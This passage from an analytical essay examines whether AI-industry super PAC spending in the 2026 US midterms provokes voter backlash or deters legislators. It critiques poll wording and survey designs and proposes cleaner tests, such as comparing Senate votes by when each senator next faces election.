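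AI was also less popular than Donald Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in a March poll that Fortune (2026) reported. Among registered voters, 38 percent viewed ICE favorably and 56 percent unfavorably.

The most relevant poll is Politico's, which Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) described in *Poll*. Two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to impose strict regulations on the AI industry or to set broad principles for it, according to a repost of the article (Viral Trends Report, *Poll*, 2026). Those two answers differ greatly, and a voter who chose broad principles might agree with Leading the Future's call for a single federal framework.

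Politico also asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates. They were much less likely to pick one backed by a group that wants looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wants tighter rules, according to BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms*. The candidates differed both in who backed them and in the policy their backers wanted, so respondents may have been voting for tighter rules and paying little attention to the money. The result therefore doesn't establish that industry money hurts a candidate.

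A cleaner test would describe the same candidate, including party and position on AI, to every respondent, but tell only a random half about the industry's backing. The difference between the two halves' responses would be the effect of that backing.

The wording of a question can also push people toward an answer. In January 2024, 76 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Public Citizen's memo cites this as evidence of strong bipartisan support. But the question, as the memo words it, includes a reason for regulation and none against it. A pollster who mentioned competition with China instead would probably get a lower number.

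Answers to even a well-worded poll question may not predict votes. A Republican who dislikes AI companies can reject a hypothetical candidate without giving anything up, but in November the alternative is usually a Democrat. To vote for the Democrat, that voter would have to care more about AI than about everything else that separates the parties, and very few voters name AI as their most important issue.

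Voters also have to know about the money before they can react to it, and the network's ads often gave no hint of it. An opponent can tell voters who paid, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina, but that takes money and time away from other attacks. The case is harder to make for an opponent who also has AI money. In Politico's poll, 41 percent said special interest groups have too much power, and some of them would presumably object to Public First too.

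The backlash may therefore be real but smaller than the hypothetical contests suggest. It should be strongest in primaries, where a voter can reject the industry's candidate without voting for the other party.

### Influence that needs no votes changed

A super PAC can also get what it wants if legislators avoid AI bills for fear of attack ads, or listen more favorably to its arguments in return for its help.

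Cox's model somewhat supports the idea that threats work. In the model, candidates choose their positions before anyone spends, knowing which groups might later spend for or against them. Cox found that super PACs slightly increased the number of challengers and pushed Democratic incumbents toward moderate positions. Opposing groups influenced a candidate's positions more than friendly ones did. He concluded that super PACs can influence candidates without coordinating with them, because candidates already know who the donors are.

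That result is weak evidence about AI legislation, because the model places candidates on a general political scale, and a legislator can quietly drop an AI bill without moving on that scale. The estimates also depend on Cox's assumptions about what candidates and donors want. Kenkel and Meisels used a similar model and found that super PACs spend as if they care only about winning seats, not policy. That finding may describe the big party-aligned groups better than Leading the Future, which supports both parties and chooses candidates partly for their views on AI.

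The most cited example is the crypto industry. A CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu attributes a major bill to Fairshake's spending in 2024. Members of Congress may well have voted with that money in mind. But the same election gave Republicans the White House and the Senate, and their leaders were friendlier to crypto, so the bill might have passed without Fairshake.

For AI, the public evidence is mostly commentary, such as Molly White's remark to Michigan Public that the spending is meant to warn other candidates. Her explanation of the super PACs' motive is plausible, but it doesn't show how the candidates responded. Axios noted after the June primaries that the industry's fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters. That visibility could make it harder for legislators to drop an AI bill quietly.

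The network's spending on safe incumbents was more likely aimed at gaining access to them, which is no easier to observe. Federal lobbying reports list the chamber of Congress a lobbyist contacted but not the individual members, so outsiders can't check whether the members the network helped gave it more of their time.

A Senate vote on a federal AI framework would allow a better test of deterrence. Senators serve six-year terms, so some will face voters in 2028 and others not until 2030 or 2032. If senators fear industry money, those with the nearest elections should side with the industry more often than colleagues from the same party. Because the public wants regulation, an approaching election should otherwise make them less likely to side with the industry, so a clear difference in the industry's favor would be hard to explain without the money.
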